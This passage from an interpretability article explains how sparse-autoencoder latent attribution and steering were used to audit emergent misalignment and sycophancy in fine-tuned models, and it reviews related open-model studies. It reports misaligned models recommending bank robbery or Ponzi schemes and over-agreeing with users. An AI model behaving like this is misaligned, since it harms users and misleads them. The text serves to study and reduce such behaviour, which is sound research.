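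Patching was not enough in the larger XOR network, where it left 159 matches. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. The search for damaging removals in the previous section is a test of this kind, and the six-piece explanation of "her" failed it. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Potts cites a proof that sufficiently flexible nonlinear methods can match a network to arbitrary algorithms. He thinks even a demanding test on new examples would not prevent this.

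Another response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that makes correct predictions. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of SAEs and call SAE latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space".

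Judging an explanation by its predictions is reasonable if the analyst specifies which predictions it has to get right. Both readings of the small XOR network predict its output for every input, so either is adequate for predicting outputs. Someone who plans to edit h2 needs the first reading, but could not have learned this from ordinary inputs. When two explanations have passed the same checks, the most useful next experiment is an intervention for which they predict different results. If they predict the same results for every intervention the analyst might make, it makes no practical difference which one the analyst chooses.

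## A worked audit of unwanted answers

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), who work at OpenAI, investigated why the company's models sometimes give a harmful answer to a prompt that they can also answer acceptably. They scored each latent of a large SAE by how much it favoured the harmful answer, then tested the 100 highest-scoring latents by steering.

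### The model and the earlier method

The first model they examined had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and it misbehaved on other subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier OpenAI study (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), gives an example from a model trained on bad car maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

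Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o before and after such training. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and ranked 2.1 million SAE latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, activates on the speech of morally questionable characters.

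The latents whose activation rises most need not cause the harmful answers, and steering tests only the top 1,000 in this ranking. The ranking also omits latents whose activation falls. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" latent whose activation fell more than any other latent's. Reactivating it brought the misalignment score of every misaligned model tested below 1%. Finally, the comparison requires two closely related models, only one of which gives harmful answers.

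### Scoring latents from pairs of answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed their scores from the misaligned model alone. They chose prompts to which it sometimes gave an aligned answer and sometimes a misaligned one, and collected 35 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt. The model wrote all the answers itself, which matters because the aim was to explain what caused its behaviour.

Each score estimates how ablating a latent would change an answer's loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Let $a_t$ be the middle-layer activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, and let $\bar a$ be the average activation over many prompts. The ablation replaces $a_t \cdot d_i$, the projection onto the direction $d_i$ of latent $i$, with its average value, $\bar a \cdot d_i$.

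The researchers estimate the effect by attribution patching, using the gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to $a_t$:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

The minus sign makes the score positive when the latent lowered the loss, and so made the answer more likely. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the tokens of the prompt, once for the misaligned answer and once for the aligned one.
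2. Subtract the aligned answer's average from the misaligned answer's.
3. Average the differences over all pairs, and keep the 100 latents with the largest results.
4. Steer with each of these latents, sample new answers and grade them.

The model reads the prompt before it writes anything, so the prompt's activations are identical for both answers in a pair. Only the gradients differ, and the subtraction gives

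$$\delta^{\text{bad}}_{i,t} - \delta^{\text{good}}_{i,t} = -\big((g^{\text{bad}}_t - g^{\text{good}}_t) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

The explanation target is therefore the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Comparing activations at these tokens would have shown no difference.

### One latent with invented numbers

Suppose a prompt has two tokens and a latent has an average projection of 1. All the numbers here are invented:

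| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection $a_t \cdot d$ | 2 | 3 | |
| Projection minus its average value | 1 | 2 | |
| $g_t \cdot d$ for the bad answer | −0.1 | −0.3 | |
| Score for the bad answer | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| $g_t \cdot d$ for the good answer | −0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Score for the good answer | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.05 |

The latent's final score for this pair is 0.35 − (−0.05) = 0.40. At the first token it supports both answers equally, so the subtraction cancels that support. At the second token it makes the bad answer more likely and the good one less likely. The difference sums to 0.8 over both tokens, so ablating the latent should divide the odds of the bad answer relative to the good one by about $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$, if the gradient accurately estimates the effect of ablation.

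Suppose another latent responds to health questions. Its projection is 5 above average at both tokens, and $g_t \cdot d$ is −0.2 for both answers. It scores 1.0 for the bad answer, much more than the first latent, but it also scores 1.0 for the good answer. Its final score is zero because it helps the model write any answer about health.

### Steering with the top 100

Many of the 100 latents had directions close to those of tokens such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested each latent by steering the misaligned model away from the latent's direction and a well-behaved model toward it. GPT-5 graded the new answers. For many of the latents, steering reduced misalignment in the first model or produced it in the second.

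The researchers ran the same test on the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. Fewer of these could steer in either direction, and their average effect was smaller.

In the second case, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers collected 148 pairs of answers, and attribution again produced the better list.

These comparisons are good evidence that the new procedure finds more latents that affect behaviour. They do not show that gradients are the reason, because the two lists also differ in their source, with one drawn from pairs of answers by a single model and the other from a comparison of two models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, which changes more behaviours at once, but they did not test this.

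### The "provocative" latent

The same latent ranked first in both cases. It was also the strongest latent on either list for steering a well-behaved model toward the unwanted behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing named the latent "provocative" based on three kinds of evidence. The tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, often emotionally charged. Steering the model with it produced aggressive answers that often used violent or extreme language.

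Surprisingly, one latent controls both harmful advice and excessive agreement with a user. The researchers suggest that the link is over-the-top content, which could take either form. A less interesting possibility is that strong steering makes every answer extreme, and that a grader will mark extreme answers down for almost any fault it is asked about. Grading the steered answers for several unrelated faults would help decide between these explanations. Wang and colleagues had run a similar test on the toxic persona latent, which increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors.

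### Weak points of the audit

Steering showed that moving the activations along certain directions changes how often the models misbehave, which a developer needs to know before trying to suppress a behaviour. The steering result is weaker evidence about what caused the original 35 misaligned answers, because the scores predict the effect of ablating a latent and the researchers reported no ablations. Ablating each of the top 100 latents on all 70 answers would have taken about 7,000 runs, compared with 140 million for every latent in a dictionary of two million.

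*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) includes such a test for latents found by comparing two models. Setting ten of these latents to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B substantially reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them, so other parts of the models must also contribute.

A latent can have a high score for the bad answer even when steering away from it makes that answer more likely. Suppose increasing a latent makes the bad answer less likely, with $g_t \cdot d = 0.3$, but its projection is 2 below average. Its score for the bad answer is −0.3 × (−2) = 0.6, because restoring the projection to its average would make that answer less likely. Steering the misaligned model away from this latent would lower the projection further and make the bad answer more likely. The assistant persona latent, which falls during bad-advice training, may be such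 a case. Steering every high-scoring latent in both directions would catch these cases.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also simplified the SAE by ignoring its encoder, which determines whether a latent is active, and using only the projection onto the latent's direction. Suppose one latent has the direction (1, 0), another has (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (5, 0). The SAE can represent this vector with the first latent alone, but its projection onto the second direction is still 3. The second latent can therefore receive a high score while inactive. Many directions in a dictionary of two million overlap, so some of the top 100 latents may rank highly because their directions overlap with that of an active latent.

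The researchers also used the plain gradient, although they acknowledge that saturation makes it unreliable. Steering can identify latents that were wrongly included in the list, but not those left out because of saturation.

Subtracting scores isolates the unwanted behaviour only if the paired answers differ in little else. If misaligned answers tend to be shorter, for example, latents that favour short answers will also score highly. Length caused a similar problem in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), where a few good training examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost immediately. Most of the effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad examples.

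Using pairs also limits which behaviours the method can explain. If a model always gives the bad answer to a prompt, there is no good answer to subtract, and finding a very rare behaviour takes many samples. In both cases the researchers already knew what behaviour they were looking for.

GPT-5 graded the answers and also described the provocative latent's examples and steered text, so a bias in GPT-5 could affect both the measurements and the interpretation. People could have graded a sample of the answers as a check. The audit included the previous section's comparison with random latents, but not its checks with another SAE or with random weights. It also did not test models from any other company.

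### What the prompt's words could have shown

Attribution over the words of the prompt could have used the same target, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, without requiring an SAE. In the request for quick money, it might have shown that the word "quick" favoured the bad answer.

In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave five open models multiple-choice questions with a short biography of an invented expert who endorsed a wrong answer. They then used integrated gradients to divide the score of the model's chosen answer among the words of the prompt. In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt format, the expert's biography and claim received a larger share when the model followed the expert than when it answered correctly. Within that text, the claim contributed more than the credentials.

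They also tested the claim's influence directly by moving it from before the question to after it. All five models then followed the expert more often, by up to 9.9 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues could combine results from different prompts because they had built every prompt from the same parts. The prompts in OpenAI's audit shared no structure, so a score for "quick" in one prompt was of little use for understanding the next. SAE latents are the same for every prompt, so OpenAI's researchers could average each latent's score over all the pairs.

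A map of the prompt also cannot explain why one model gives a harmful answer to a question that another answers sensibly, because the difference comes partly from extra training. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, attribute emergent misalignment to words in the training answers instead. They scored each token by how much the training had raised its likelihood, then retrained the model without letting it learn from the highest-scoring tokens. Misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while leaving out the same number of random tokens made no difference. In the Llama model, the high-scoring tokens suggested that the confident tone of the bad advice mattered more than its medical vocabulary.

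This finding may be more useful than a list of latents to a developer who has the training data, because it shows which data to change. The latents are more useful to someone who has only the finished model.

### Evidence from open models

No research group appears to have published a direct replication of the audit on open models, but several studies test parts of it.

Guo and colleagues ran the closest test of attribution as a way to choose latents. In four open models, they selected up to ten latents per task by several methods and ablated each set on new prompts. For every combination of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes. In most combinations, they also had larger average effects than sets chosen by the difference in average activation between two groups of prompts, the nearest equivalent of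 OpenAI's earlier method.

In a separate test, the researchers started with candidate latents that a statistical method had selected. Attribution ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 cases, compared with three for the statistical method's ranking and one for a probe. The tasks had short, known answers, such as a country's capital or the result of a sum, so the results may not carry over to misaligned behaviour in longer answers.

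In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the activation comparison to four open models from three families. For each model, they took the 200 latents that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most in each of three training domains. From these they chose about 30 candidates whose labels suggested a connection with misalignment or safety. A fifth of the candidates produced misalignment under steering. A latent's rank by activation change did not correlate with its effect.

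One latent in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to make the model adopt an "evil" persona, raised misalignment to 62%, compared with at most 35% from harmful training. But in two of the models, suppressing the latents that best produced misalignment did not reliably remove it from misaligned models. The provocative latent's 53% and 40% are also increases in well-behaved models, so they do not show how much suppressing it would help.

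Whether an audit has any misalignment to explain depends on both the model and its training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models after training on insecure code and found emergent misalignment consistently in only two. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no significant effect in that test, but Vetter and colleagues produced misalignment rates of 23% to 27% in the same model using different training data.

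Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested whether constraining latents found this way can prevent misalignment. They compared a normal and a misaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used steering to select 20 latents, and then repeated the training on bad advice with a penalty for moving those latents in the misaligned direction. Across six kinds of training data, misalignment fell by 93%, and incoherent answers rose by less than three percentage points. Two language models graded the answers, which came from prompts not used to select the latents. Penalising the latents whose activations changed most, without the steering step, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

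When training ran longer, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search and found other latents in the same layer that could now steer the behaviour. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.
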